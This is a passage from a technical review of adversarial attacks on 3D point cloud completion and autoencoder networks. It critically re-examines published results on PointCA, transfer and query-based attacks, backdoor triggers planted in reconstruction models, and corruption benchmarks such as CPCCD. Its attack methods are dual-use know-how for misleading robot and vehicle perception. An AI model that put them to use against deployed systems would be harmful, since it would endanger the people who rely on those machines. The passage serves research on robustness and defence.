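The lower half of the table uses only targets that the classifier recognises. The success rate of the output attack rises to 76.0 percent, but the gap to the clean targets also widens, from 9 points to 15. This suggests that the attack loses some of the features that make a shape recognisable, and that the atypical targets in the upper half partly hide this loss. The latent attack loses more, falling 32 points short of the clean targets even though it changes the input slightly more than the output attack.

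### The PointCA test on four completion networks

Hu and colleagues used ModelNet10, a set of computer models in ten classes: bathtubs, beds, chairs, desks, dressers, monitors, night stands, sofas, tables and toilets. They rendered partial scans of 1,024 points with a simulated depth camera and attacked PCN, RFA, GRNet and VRCNet. They picked 20 source scans at random from each class and, for each scan, used the five nearest shapes in every other class as targets. This gave 20 × 10 × 9 × 5 = 9,000 source-target pairs, and the averages include all of them.

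These 9,000 attacks start from only 200 scans, each used 45 times. The sample is large enough to show the big differences between attacks and random noise, but it provides less evidence about small differences between networks than 9,000 different scans would.

The forced targets affect the averages in two opposite ways. Some pairs are easy, such as a dresser and a night stand, which can have nearly the same shape once scaled to the same size. Others, such as a bed and a toilet, have little in common, and an attacker free to choose would avoid them. The averages therefore do not measure the attacker's best option or the typical outcome of an attack that only aims to cause an error. The untargeted test on autoencoders suggests that a free choice would make the attack less visible, though possibly also less harmful.

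Each scan also contains one isolated object. A robot would first have to separate the object from the floor and nearby objects, and some stray points would remain. PointCA's results don't show how well the attack would work under those conditions, or on cars and pedestrians, which ModelNet10 doesn't include.

The movement limits are also large because the scans are sparse. With 1,024 points, a flat, square surface facing the sensor would be 32 points across. The earlier grid example allows movement of 9.4 spacings at $\eta=5$, which is about 30 percent of that width.

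### How close the completed shapes came to the target

The table gives the average T-NRE at $\eta=5$, with unsquared Chamfer distances. As a control, Hu and colleagues added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the scans.

| Network | Random noise | Geometry PointCA | Latent PointCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 4.388 | 1.355 | 1.745 |
| RFA | 4.878 | 1.743 | 2.649 |
| GRNet | 4.617 | 1.638 | 3.958 |
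| VRCNet | 4.789 | 1.924 | 1.943 |

The comparison has no row for an unaltered scan, so random noise gives the closest available estimate of the score without an attack. An output that remains a chair is 4 to 5 times as far from the target table as a normal completion of that table. Geometry PointCA closes most of the gap between the random-noise score and a perfect score of 1: about 90 percent on PCN, 82 percent on GRNet, 81 percent on RFA and 76 percent on VRCNet. Latent PointCA closes 78 percent on PCN and 75 percent on VRCNet, but only 57 percent on RFA and 18 percent on GRNet.

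The results for the random-noise control barely differ between $\eta=2.5$ and $\eta=5$, which means that the noise did not grow with the limit. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 moves a point by about 0.03 on average, whereas the dense point in the previous section's worked example could move by 0.175 at $\eta=5$. The control therefore doesn't establish how much harm noise as large as the attack's changes would do. It still supports the conclusion that noise doesn't steer a completion towards a particular target, since more noise would be unlikely to do so by accident.

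PCN looks like the easiest network to attack, but part of its low T-NRE comes from its higher normal error, which is the denominator of the metric. Geometry PointCA leaves the output 0.018 from the target on PCN, 0.019 on RFA and GRNet, and 0.021 on VRCNet. Dividing these distances by the T-NRE values gives a rough normal error of 0.013 for PCN and about 0.011 for RFA and VRCNet. PCN completes the targets less accurately even from real scans of them, so an attacked output at the same distance from the target gets a lower T-NRE. From PCN to VRCNet, T-NRE rises by 42 percent, but the absolute distance rises by only about 17 percent.

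The averages also don't show how much the attacks' results vary. Nearly 30 percent of Geometry PointCA's attacks on PCN had a T-NRE below 1, compared with 15 percent on RFA. In those cases, the altered scan of the source produced a better copy of the target than a real scan of the target would. Hu and colleagues report that most of the attacks had a T-NRE below 2.

Doubling the movement scale $\eta$ from 2.5 to 5 improved Geometry PointCA only slightly, lowering its T-NRE by 11 percent on PCN, 9 percent on RFA, 5 percent on GRNet and 4 percent on VRCNet. The attack achieved most of its effect at the tighter setting, so it does not depend on the very loose limits at $\eta=5$.

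Compared with random noise, Geometry PointCA reduced the Chamfer distance from the target by 60 to 68 percent, but the earth mover's distance by only 28 to 38 percent. The attack minimises Chamfer distance directly, so it can achieve a low value by placing some points near every part of the target, even if their density is wrong. Normal completions also have uneven density, and the published distances don't separate that unevenness from any the attack adds.

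For the question of safety, the distance from the true shape matters more. Without an attack, the four networks' completions were 0.010 to 0.011 from the true source shape. Geometry PointCA at $\eta=5$ raised this to 0.042 on PCN, 0.032 on RFA and VRCNet, and 0.030 on GRNet. The error therefore roughly quadrupled on PCN and tripled on the other networks. (The filters that Hu and colleagues tried reduced the error without removing it.)

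In unsquared distances, the output attack on the autoencoder had a T-NRE of about 1.05, well below the 1.36 to 1.92 of Geometry PointCA. This gap doesn't show that completion networks are harder to steer, because Lang and colleagues kept the best of five targets, while Hu and colleagues averaged over all five, and the two attacks limit point movement in different ways. When the autoencoder attack used random targets, its T-NRE was 2.01, or about 1.42 in unsquared distances, close to the result on PCN. These figures are not enough to tell which kind of network is more vulnerable, but they don't support the idea that a missing half of the shape makes the attack much easier.

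### The fall from 77.9 to 16.7 percent

The most prominent result of *PointCA* is a fall in classification accuracy from 77.9 percent on clean scans to 16.7 percent after the Geometry PointCA attack. Hu and colleagues measured this by passing PCN's completed shapes to a separate classifier, PointNet++, a successor of PointNet that also examines local neighbourhoods. The accuracy is that of PointNet++, since a completion network does not classify shapes. After the attack, a result counted as correct if PointNet++ assigned the completed shape to the source's class.

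The fall therefore measures how often one particular classifier stops assigning the completed shape to the source class. The corresponding fall for Lang and colleagues' output attack is from 91.7 to 11.4 percent. Neither figure shows which class the classifier assigned instead. For PCN, PointNet++ assigned the target class in 43.2 percent of the attacks, which leaves about 40 percent in which it assigned some third class.

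| Network | Clean scan, source class | Geometry PointCA, source class | Geometry PointCA, target class | Latent PointCA, source class | Latent PointCA, target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 77.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% | 15.1% | 46.7% |
| RFA | 64.6% | 19.9% | 28.5% | 17.3% | 29.6% |
| GRNet | 75.0% | 20.7% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 12.5% |
| VRCNet | 80.3% | 31.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 50.7% |

PointCA clearly steers the output toward the target class, although it succeeds only 43 percent of the time. If the attack had no effect, PointNet++ would still mislabel 22 percent of PCN's outputs. Because each source is paired with all nine other classes equally often, a ninth of those errors would match the target by chance, for a success rate of about 2.5 percent.

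The upper end of the scale is harder to establish. Like the attack by Lang and colleagues, PointCA selects targets close to the source, so its ceiling is probably also well below 100 percent, and perhaps below the 77.9 percent for clean sources. The table includes no such test on clean targets. It also has no test on scans with random noise, so some of the fall in accuracy might come from general damage to the scan.

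Hu and colleagues also claim that the attack degrades performance by at least 60 percent, but their results don't fully support this. They tested two versions of the attack on four networks with three classifiers, PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, which makes 24 combinations. If the claim refers to the relative fall in accuracy, it holds for 20 of them. Three of the exceptions are for Latent PointCA on GRNet, where accuracy fell by 47 percent with PointNet, 52 percent with PointNet++ and 54 percent with DGCNN. The fourth is for Geometry PointCA on VRCNet, where DGCNN's accuracy fell from 67.1 to 27.3 percent, a relative fall of 59 percent. If the claim refers to percentage points, it fails for 18 combinations.

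The VRCNet miss is trivial, but the GRNet cases are a real exception.

### Why the latent attack failed on GRNet and did well on VRCNet

On GRNet, Latent PointCA achieved a T-NRE of 3.958, not far below the 4.617 of random noise. Doubling the movement scale had lowered T-NRE only from 3.970 to 3.958, which suggests that the attack was optimising the wrong quantity.

GRNet's architecture is a plausible explanation. Xie and colleagues built its 3D convolutional network with connections that carry features from early layers directly to the decoder, bypassing the most compressed representation. If an attacker matches only that representation, information about the source can still reach the output through these connections. PCN's decoder, by contrast, receives only the latent vector. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require removing the connections and rerunning the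 attack.

However, GRNet is vulnerable to Geometry PointCA, which follows gradients through the whole network. The attack reached a T-NRE of 1.638 on GRNet, better than on RFA or VRCNet. An attacker who knows only the encoder would struggle with GRNet, but access to the whole model would remove that difficulty.

The targeted attack on GRNet mostly failed, but it still made the outputs harder to classify correctly. PointNet's accuracy on them fell from 79.4 to 41.8 percent. It assigned the target class in only 14.6 percent of cases and another wrong class in the remaining 44 percent. A robot that relies on the completed shape could be misled in those cases too, although a wrong label alone doesn't show how far the surface has moved.

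VRCNet shows the opposite pattern. The two versions of PointCA have almost the same T-NRE, 1.924 for Geometry and 1.943 for Latent, but PointNet++ classified the output as the target class in 27.8 percent of Geometry attacks and 50.7 percent of Latent attacks. Outputs that are equally far from the target in Chamfer distance can evidently differ greatly in how recognisable they are as the target class.

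One possible reason is that Latent PointCA pushes the network towards the internal state that a real scan of the target produces, so the decoder outputs its usual sort of shape. Geometry PointCA can produce any arrangement of points with a low Chamfer distance, including ones that resemble no real object. The Latent outputs are slightly closer to the target than the Geometry outputs in earth mover's distance (0.099 against 0.106), which is consistent with this explanation.

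Hu and colleagues conclude from the classifier results that matching latent vectors affects later tasks more than matching shapes does, but this advantage comes almost entirely from VRCNet. Averaged over the three classifiers, matching latent vectors instead of shapes raised the share of VRCNet outputs classified as the target class from 26 to 46 percent. The share rose by about two points on PCN and RFA and fell from 30 to 13 percent on GRNet. Which version works better therefore depends on the network, and T-NRE alone would not have shown this.

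### Attacks on newer completion networks

All four networks in the PointCA test date from 2018 to 2021. Many newer designs use transformers, as AdaPoinTr does, or diffusion, which builds a shape by removing noise step by step. Searches of arXiv and the web in late 2026 found no adversarial attack on a completion network of either kind. The searches did not cover attacks on scene completion or occupancy prediction, which predict the filled space around a vehicle or robot instead of one object's surface.

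Several papers sound related but use generative models to attack classifiers, rather than attacking the generative models themselves. *Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion using Diffusion Models* (2024) completes shapes with a diffusion model to produce point clouds that a classifier mislabels. *NoPain* (2025) uses two pretrained autoencoders, one of them based on diffusion, for the same purpose. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) adds adversarial noise during the steps of a diffusion model and reports success rates above 90 percent against classifiers. Tesema and colleagues tested completion networks in 2025, but with ordinary corruption instead of optimised attacks.

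The closest later work that attacks a reconstruction network uses backdoors. A backdoor attack tampers with training so that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Blackhole*, planted backdoors in FoldingNet, an autoencoder that bends a flat grid into a 3D shape, and in an autoencoder with a diffusion decoder. They added a trigger to 10 percent of the training shapes and trained the model to output a fixed target, such as a monitor, whenever the trigger was present.

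The choice of trigger made a large difference. On ModelNet10, a small ball of extra points brought FoldingNet's output to within 0.0015 of the target in Chamfer distance. With a trigger that gently warps the whole shape, the distance was 0.0044 on ModelNet10 and 0.0221 on ShapeNetPart. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the source's geometry, which survives in the latent vector and pulls the output towards the original object. When they made the warp stronger, less of that geometry remained and the output moved towards the target.

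They then added a training penalty that stops the latent vectors of triggered shapes from clustering by source class. On ShapeNetPart, it cut the warp trigger's distance from the target to 0.0138. With the diffusion decoder, tested on ModelNet10, the penalty reduced that distance from 0.0103 to 0.0088, while the ball trigger came within 0.001 of the target without it. A diffusion decoder therefore does not protect against an attacker who controls training. Control of training is a much stronger assumption than access to a finished model, and these results do not show whether small changes to a scan could mislead a diffusion model trained without tampering.

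The competition between source and target might have a different outcome in completion. A partial scan contains less of the source's geometry, so it could do less to keep the output close to the source. But a network that keeps the scanned points in its output would preserve the visible side however the attacker changed the hidden side. Yang and colleagues leave the effect of backdoors on completion to future work.

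PointCA could attack a transformer such as AdaPoinTr without any new principle, because its optimisation loop only needs gradients from the output back to the scan. Attacking a diffusion network would take more computation, since the gradients have to pass through many denoising steps and the output varies with the initial random noise. The lack of published attacks on these networks is therefore more likely due to a lack of attempts than to demonstrated resistance.

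## Tests of transfer to models the attacker cannot see

The attacks described so far all used gradients from the network under attack. Outsiders rarely have these, because companies seldom publish the weights of the perception software in their products. Attackers usually build the adversarial scan on a similar network that they can download or train, called a surrogate, and hope that the scan also works on the target.

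In tests on autoencoders, a scan altered to make one network output the attacker's chosen shape mostly fails to produce that shape on another network. How much the scan still damages the second network's output is less clear, because Lang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues measured transfer only by distance from the target shape.

### Transfer between autoencoders

Lang and colleagues tested their adversarial clouds on three autoencoders they had not attacked. One had the same architecture as the attacked model but started training from different random weights. The others were FoldingNet and AtlasNet, which builds a surface from several bent patches. The distances below are squared Chamfer distances from the target, multiplied by 1,000.

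| Network that receives the altered cloud | Latent attack, distance | Latent attack, T-NRE | Output attack, distance | Output attack, T-NRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked autoencoder | 1.40 | 2.16 | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| Same architecture, different initial weights | 3.65 | 5.70 | 4.26 | 7.51 |
| AtlasNet | 5.03 | 7.90 | 7.60 | 13.23 |
| FoldingNet | 8.01 | 12.88 | 10.10 | 17.39 |

Retraining the same architecture raised the output attack's T-NRE from 1.11 to 7.51. Knowing a product's design is therefore much less useful to an attacker than having its weights. The latent attack is weaker than the output attack on the original autoencoder but transfers better to all three others. Lang and colleagues attribute the better transfer to its use of only the encoder's gradients, which they say makes it less closely fitted to one model.

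The denominator of T-NRE is always the error of the autoencoder that Lang and colleagues attacked, not of the one that receives the cloud. Dividing distance by T-NRE therefore gives nearly the same number in every row, about 0.57 for the output attack and 0.64 for the latent attack. If FoldingNet reconstructs clean shapes less accurately than the attacked autoencoder, part of its 17.39 does not come from the attack.

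The table also has no row for a clean cloud, so it doesn't show what a complete failure would look like, but the white-box results allow a rough estimate. The output attack's reconstructions there were very close to the target and 9.64 from the source, so source and target must be about that far apart. An autoencoder that rebuilt the source would therefore score about 9.6 in the distance columns. Compared with that value, the output attack still moves the reconstruction more than half of the way to the target on the retrained autoencoder and about a fifth of the way on AtlasNet, but no closer on FoldingNet.

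In one example, Lang and colleagues altered a point cloud of a boat so that the attacked autoencoder output an aeroplane. The other three autoencoders output hybrids of the two shapes. Lang and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder mostly captures the essence of its input and ignores its peculiarities. Max pooling may also limit transfer, because a displaced point that supplies the maximum for a feature in one network may not do so in another, where the source's own points would still determine that feature.

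### PointCA across completion networks

Hu and colleagues ran the only transfer test on completion networks. They altered scans to attack one network, fed them to other networks, and plotted the distance between output and target for each combination. They conclude that most of the scans "can have a certain transferable effect".

This modest claim is hard to use because Hu and colleagues don't define how small the distance must be to count as an effect, and they don't compare the transferred scans with random noise in their discussion. In their white-box tests, random noise left the output 0.052 to 0.056 from the target, and Geometry PointCA left it about 0.02 away. A transferred scan that scores 0.05 has therefore had almost no effect, and a score of 0.037 is only halfway between the results for random noise and the white-box attack. The claim is consistent with a partial pull towards the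 target for some pairs of networks, but it doesn't support the conclusion that an attacker could choose the output of an unseen completion network.

### A missed target can still leave a wrong shape

The boat-aeroplane hybrids match the aeroplane poorly, but they are also wrong as boats, so a transferred scan can still be harmful when its T-NRE is high.

Lang and colleagues' numbers give a rough minimum for how much the transferred attack damages the retrained autoencoder's output. Taking square roots as before puts the source and target about 3.1 units apart and the transferred output 2.1 units from the target, so the output must be at least 1.0 unit from the source. A clean reconstruction is 0.76 units from the source, so the attack increases the error by at least about a third, and by more if the output doesn't lie on the direct path between the two shapes. This is only an estimate, because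 it uses averages and because Chamfer distances don't strictly add up like lengths.

No such minimum exists for the output attack on FoldingNet. A distance of 10.10 from the target could mean that the network produced an undamaged boat, or that it produced a shape resembling neither a boat nor an aeroplane. PointCA's transfer results are ambiguous in the same way wherever the distance from the target stays high. Measuring S-NRE on the receiving network would resolve the ambiguity, provided that the test also included random noise of the same size.

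### Why fooling a classifier need not change the shape

Far more work exists on attacking classifiers, so an attacker might try to reuse those methods. Lang and colleagues tested this with an attack by Xiang and colleagues, which shifts points until a classifier outputs a chosen label. It succeeded every time against their PointNet classifier. When they passed the altered clouds through the autoencoder and classified the reconstructions, only 1 percent still received the attacker's label.

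The geometry barely changed either. S-NRE averaged 1.32 (about 1.15 in terms of length rather than squared length), compared with 24.67 for the output attack. In one case, the classifier labelled an altered table as a sofa, but the autoencoder still reconstructed a table.

Hu and colleagues found much the same for completion. They trained PointNet++ on partial scans, attacked it with the same method at a success rate of nearly 100 percent, and gave the altered scans to the completion networks. The classifier attack did slightly worse than random noise on all four networks in T-NRE, which was between 4.54 and 5.15, and slightly better on all four in earth mover's distance. The differences were small and in opposite directions, so the attack evidently didn't steer the completions.

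One reason is that a small change in a classifier's scores can change its label. If a classifier scores a chair 0.52 for "chair" and 0.48 for "table", moving 0.03 from the first score to the second changes the label to "table", and the attack has succeeded. A similarly small change in a completion network's output produces only a slightly different chair. Classifiers can also ignore geometry that doesn't help them tell classes apart, whereas completion networks need it.

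The difference in task may not be the whole explanation, because Xiang and colleagues' attack also transfers badly from one classifier to another. In tests reported in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attack's examples built on PointNet fooled PointNet++ and DGCNN only 7 to 10 percent of the time. An attack fitted so closely to one classifier would probably fail on a different network, whatever that network's task. Neither Lang and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tried a classifier attack designed to transfer.

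### Classifier attacks designed to transfer

Pang and colleagues developed such an attack. They observed that different classifiers rely on much the same parts of an object, such as the nose, wings and tail of an aeroplane. Ordinary attacks damage any feature that the surrogate uses, including features that other networks lack. Pang and colleagues instead take a middle layer of the surrogate, use gradients to weight its features by their importance for the class, and concentrate the damage on the important ones. For a clean cloud $x$ and an altered cloud $x'$, they minimise

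$$-L_{\text{cls}}(x')+\alpha\sum_j G_jA_j(x')+\beta\,\text{CD}(x',x)$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification error, $A_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $G_j$ is its weight. The last term keeps the cloud close to the original, and a hard limit $\varepsilon$ caps the movement. The choice of layer matters. On DGCNN, the second convolutional layer worked best, which Pang and colleagues attribute to the first layer not having learned the important features yet and the later ones being too specific to DGCNN.

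The table gives the percentage of altered clouds that the receiving classifier mislabelled at $\varepsilon=0.18$, for the single-scale version of PointNet++.

| Surrogate | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 100 | 80.6 | 39.3 |
| PointNet++ | 18.1 | 100 | 38.3 |
| DGCNN | 29.3 | 88.9 | 100 |

The success rate averaged 53.1 percent over all transfers, including those with a multi-scale PointNet++, compared with 40.2 percent for the best earlier attack and 12.2 percent for Xiang and colleagues' attack. The feature term accounts for nearly all of the gain. Without it, transfer from PointNet to DGCNN fell to about 2 percent. But the rates vary widely with the source and target models, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't predict the success rate.

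Newer papers report mixed progress. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) reports typical improvements of 8 to 12 percent over Pang and colleagues' attack, and about 15 percent on harder targets such as the transformer PCT. *Topo-ADV* (2026), which changes a cloud's topology, reached only 21.2 percent when transferred from DGCNN to PointNet and 22.9 percent in the other direction, also at $\varepsilon=0.18$.

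Pang and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, so their 53.1 percent is not comparable with a low T-NRE, which requires the output to resemble one particular shape. The closest equivalent for completion would be the share of scans whose S-NRE exceeds a threshold.

An attacker could adapt the attack to completion by maximising the distance between the completed shape and the true one instead of the classification error. It is not known whether completion networks share important features the way classifiers do. PCN pools over individual points and GRNet works on a grid, so these two may well share fewer than classifiers do.

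### "Adversarial shape completion" attacks classifiers

*Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion using Diffusion Models* uses a completion network to attack classifiers, rather than attacking the completion network itself. Dai and Xiao start with 200 points of a shape, and a pretrained diffusion model fills in the rest over 1,000 denoising steps. During the last fifth of these steps, they also move the 200 most influential new points in the direction that increases a surrogate classifier's error. They generate 20 views of each partial shape and keep only those that the surrogate misclassifies. The result is a new object that can differ completely from the original, so an attacker who has to disguise changes to an existing scan couldn't use the method in the same way.

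With PointNet as the only surrogate, the attack fooled seven other classifiers 36.6 percent of the time on average. A stronger version, which used three surrogates and averaged over random subsets of the points, fooled the five classifiers that were not surrogates 90.1 percent of the time. Using several surrogates would also be easy to try on completion networks, for example by attacking PCN, RFA and GRNet together and testing on VRCNet.

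Dai and Xiao's results also show how much transfer rates depend on the test. PF-Attack, the best earlier method in Pang and colleagues' comparison, fooled PCT in 23.4 percent of cases in that comparison but in only 1.2 percent in Dai and Xiao's test. Both tests used PointNet as the surrogate and similar limits (0.18 and 0.16), but they used different datasets. Dai and Xiao point out that attacks succeed more often on classes with few training examples. In ShapeNet, the five largest classes hold half the data but accounted for only 14 percent of the successful attacks. A plain gradient attack had an average success rate of about 1 percent on the well-represented classes they selected and 9.2 percent on the whole test set.

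*Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* also reports success rates that vary with the data. Without using the classifiers' gradients, its attack had success rates of 86 to 87 percent against three classifiers on ModelNet40. On ShapeNet chairs, the rate was 70 percent for PointNet++ and 64 percent for CurveNet.

When Pang and colleagues switched from computer models of objects to ScanObjectNN, a dataset of real scans that include background and noise, transfer from PointNet to PCT rose from 30.4 to 63.6 percent. They attributed the general rise in transfer on this dataset to the classifiers' poor performance on real scans, not to the attack.

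### Attacks that need only the model's answers

An attacker who can submit scans to the target and see its outputs does not need a surrogate. *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Tao et al., 2024) shows that the predicted label alone is enough to attack a classifier. The attack blends a source cloud with a cloud from another class until the blend sits on the boundary where the label changes. It then moves the blend along this boundary towards the source, querying the classifier to check that the label is still wrong.

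Liu and colleagues connect each point in a cloud to its neighbours, break down the shape into coarse and fine patterns over this graph, and blend the patterns with those of another cloud. Averaging the two clouds' coordinates would produce a jumble, because the points have no matching order. Against PointNet, the altered clouds had an average Chamfer distance of 0.0011 from the originals, compared with 0.0064 for a white-box attack. Each cloud took 2.42 seconds to alter, rather than the white-box attack's 1.72.

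A completion network doesn't output labels, so it has no decision boundary for an attacker to follow. An attacker could create one by counting every output within a certain distance of the target as a success, but would need to see the completed cloud to check this. The distance itself would then give them much more information than a yes or no. They could move one input coordinate slightly, measure how the distance changes, and repeat this for every coordinate to estimate the gradient.

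That would take more than 600,000 queries for one scan, because PointCA's scans have 1,024 points, or 3,072 coordinates, and its loop runs for 200 steps. Testing random combinations of coordinates would need fewer queries but give a noisier estimate. An online completion service might allow 600,000 queries. In a vehicle or robot, the completed cloud normally stays inside the system, and an outsider sees only what the machine does, such as whether it brakes. This is again a yes-or-no answer, but it also depends on the planner, the other sensors and the machine's earlier measurements.

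## Benchmarks of ordinary noise, clutter and missing points

A completion network in a robot or vehicle receives flawed scans every day, even without an attack. For example, a chair may stand close to a wall, its legs may merge with the floor, or another object may block part of it from view. Benchmarks of ordinary corruption measure how much such flaws harm the output on average. Networks trained only on clean scans do badly when background points enter the scan, but further training on corrupted scans recovers most of the lost performance. Randomly missing points have little effect. However, an attacker can choose the most harmful flaw rather than a typical one, and no benchmark of completion networks tests for that.

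In the notation used above, let $c$ be a corruption from a set $C$. An average-case test estimates the mean error over random draws from the set, and a worst-case test looks for the largest error in it:

$$\text{average}=\mathbb{E}_{c\in C}\big[d(f(c(X^P)),X)\big]\qquad\text{worst}=\max_{c\in C}\,d(f(c(X^P)),X)$$

The worst-case error can't be lower than the average, so a high average error also indicates a security weakness if an attacker can produce the same corruption. A much higher worst-case error is possible even when the average is low. If one corruption in 10,000 causes an error of 0.05 and all others cause 0.007, the rare one raises the average by less than 0.1 percent.

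### A corrupted dataset modelled on real scans

Tesema and colleagues built the Corrupted Point Cloud Completion Dataset (CPCCD), which they describe as the first robustness benchmark for completion. They inspected ScanObjectNN scans by eye and listed the flaws they saw. Real scans have no complete shape to compare the output with, so they imitated these flaws on the synthetic partial scans of the PCN dataset.

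| Corruption | Change to the partial scan |
|---|---|
| Nearby objects | Adds one to three simple shapes, such as a disc or a cube, 0.05 to 0.2 from the object |
| Wall | Adds a flat vertical surface 0.01 to 0.05 behind the object |
| Floor | Adds floor points if the scan includes the bottom quarter of the object |
| Occlusion | Deletes between 1/8 and 1/3 of the points, in the outline of one to four simple shapes |
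| Jitter | Displaces a few points by 0.01 to 0.05 and drags them another 0.02 to 0.04 in a random direction |
| Rotation | Turns the scan by up to 10 degrees about each axis |
| Scaling | Resizes the scan by a factor between 0.25 and 2 |

An eighth version combines two to seven of these corruptions at random. The added objects form dense clusters because Tesema and colleagues wanted clutter that a basic outlier filter would not remove. The severity of each corruption varies at random within its range. This is realistic, but each score therefore averages mild and severe cases and doesn't show how severe a corruption must be before a network fails.

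### How networks trained on clean scans coped

The test covers 1,200 objects, 150 from each category. Besides the networks already described, it includes PoinTr, the predecessor of AdaPoinTr, and SnowflakeNet, another transformer. The table gives the unsquared Chamfer distance between output and true shape, multiplied by 1,000, for networks that were never trained on the corruptions.

| Network | Clean | Nearby objects | Wall | Floor | Occlusion | Jitter | Rotation | Scaling | Combined |
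|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoldingNet | 26.5 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 42.3 | 26.5 | 27.0 | 29.4 | 44.8 | 51.7 |
| PCN | 33.1 | 40.0 | 50.8 | 39.0 | 33.2 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 45.1 | 58.4 |
| GRNet | 24.7 | 25.8 | 48.2 | 35.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| PoinTr | 8.4 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 14.7 | 24.3 | 35.6 |
| SnowflakeNet | 8.2 | 15.2 | 26.7 | 18.7 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 21.8 | 35.4 |
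| AdaPoinTr | 6.5 | 14.8 | 25.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 11.7 | 15.9 | 23.0 | 36.7 |
| DWCNet | 6.5 | 14.8 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 6.5 | 11.9 | 15.9 | 273.6 | 57.9 |

Placing a wall behind an object nearly quadruples AdaPoinTr's error. In one example, several networks completed a chair in front of a wall as a sofa. PointCA had to optimise its perturbations to get comparable results, with errors three to four times the normal level and outputs that sometimes belonged to another class. Putting a board behind a chair requires no such optimisation, and anyone can do it. However, a wall is a far more visible change, and the two tests use different objects and mostly different networks.

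The scores for rotation and scaling are harder to interpret. Tesema and colleagues describe scaling as a mismatch between the input and the true shape, so a network that completes a half-size chair perfectly at half size gets a large error, though that completion might be correct for a robot. Rotation has the same problem, since turning a shape by 10 degrees moves a point 0.5 units from the axis by about 0.09 units. Tesema and colleagues note that the completions of rotated scans looked better than one would expect from their distances.

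A more serious problem is that the older networks' errors are much higher in the CPCCD test than in other papers. PCN's error on clean scans is 33.1 here, but Yu and colleagues and *PointMAC* (2025) both list 9.64. GRNet and FoldingNet score 24.7 and 26.5, but *Enhancing Performance of 3D Point Completion Network using Consistency Loss* (Wijaya, Goenawan and Kong, 2024) lists 8.83 and 14.31. The figures for PoinTr and AdaPoinTr match the published ones almost exactly, so something probably went wrong in running the three older networks. Tesema and colleagues themselves report that GRNet's coarse and dense outputs were out of alignment. FoldingNet also has identical scores for nearby objects and walls on every metric, which looks like a copying error.

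A network that is already far from the true shape has less accuracy to lose, so the rise of only 4 percent in GRNet's error with nearby objects isn't evidence that its grid resists clutter. Tesema and colleagues also conclude from the completed shapes that PCN and FoldingNet adjust better to changes in size and angle, while the transformers preserve more detail. The anomalous baselines also weaken this comparison.

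Comparisons among the transformers are safer. AdaPoinTr leads on clean scans but does slightly worse than PoinTr and SnowflakeNet under combined corruption. Its error under jitter is also higher than theirs, even though its training includes a denoising task with Gaussian noise. Accuracy on clean scans therefore doesn't predict robustness, and training on one kind of noise doesn't necessarily improve robustness to another.

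### What training on corrupted scans repairs

Tesema and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks by training them further on the combined corruptions. The errors below are in the same units.

| Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | Combined, before | Combined, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoldingNet | 26.5 | 16.2 | 51.7 | 19.6 |
| PCN | 33.1 | 31.9 | 58.4 | 36.1 |
| GRNet | 24.7 | 33.0 | 63.5 | 40.5 |
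| PoinTr | 8.4 | 8.8 | 35.6 | 17.7 |
| SnowflakeNet | 8.2 | 10.1 | 35.4 | 18.5 |
| AdaPoinTr | 6.5 | 8.2 | 36.7 | 10.3 |
| DWCNet | 6.5 | 7.7 | 57.9 | 9.8 |

AdaPoinTr improved the most among the existing networks. Its error on scans with a wall fell from 25.0 to 8.7, close to its error on clean scans, but its error on clean scans rose by 25 percent. The same program generated the training and test corruptions, so the results don't show how accurate the networks would be on scans with flaws the program never produces, such as reflections in a mirror.

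An earlier training method, by Wijaya and colleagues, does not need a catalogue of flaws. It addresses the ambiguity of partial scans, which can lead a network to settle on a shape between two possible objects. Their consistency loss therefore shows the network $n$ partial scans of one object at a time and penalises differences between the completions. With $\hat X_i$ for the completion of scan $i$, it adds two terms to the usual training error:

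$$\alpha\,\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{CD}(\hat X_i,\hat X_j)+\beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\text{CD}(\hat X_i,X)$$

The left-hand term makes the completions consistent with each other, and the right-hand term keeps them all close to the true shape. Three scans per object gave the best balance of accuracy and training time.

On clean PCN scans the loss made almost no difference, lowering AdaPoinTr's error from 6.53 to 6.51. It helped more when Wijaya and colleagues trained networks on scans with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, lowering the error from 7.10 to 6.32 for AdaPoinTr and from 11.12 to 10.01 for PCN. The paper labels these noisy results as squared distances, although their size fits unsquared ones. If they are unsquared, the networks trained with the loss completed noisy scans more accurately than clean ones (6.32 against 6.51 for AdaPoinTr), which is implausible. The 10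 percent gain can therefore be used to compare results within the noise test, but not to measure how much damage the noise did.

### DWCNet and its noise management module

Tesema and colleagues propose DWCNet, which adds a noise management module between the encoder and decoder of AdaPoinTr. The module processes the encoder's patch features along two paths. The clean path uses self-attention, which lets each patch's feature draw on all the others, and the noisy path uses convolutions of three widths. Only the clean path's output goes to the decoder.

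Training teaches the module which features belong where. Because the corruptions are synthetic, the clean version of every corrupted scan is available. Let $u_i$ be the clean-path features, $v_j$ the noisy-path features and $w_i$ the features of the clean scan, all scaled to the same length so that a dot product measures similarity. With $m$ features and a constant $t$, the module's training error is

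$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i u_i\cdot w_i+t\log\sum_{i\neq j}\exp\!\left(\frac{u_i\cdot v_j}{t}\right)$$

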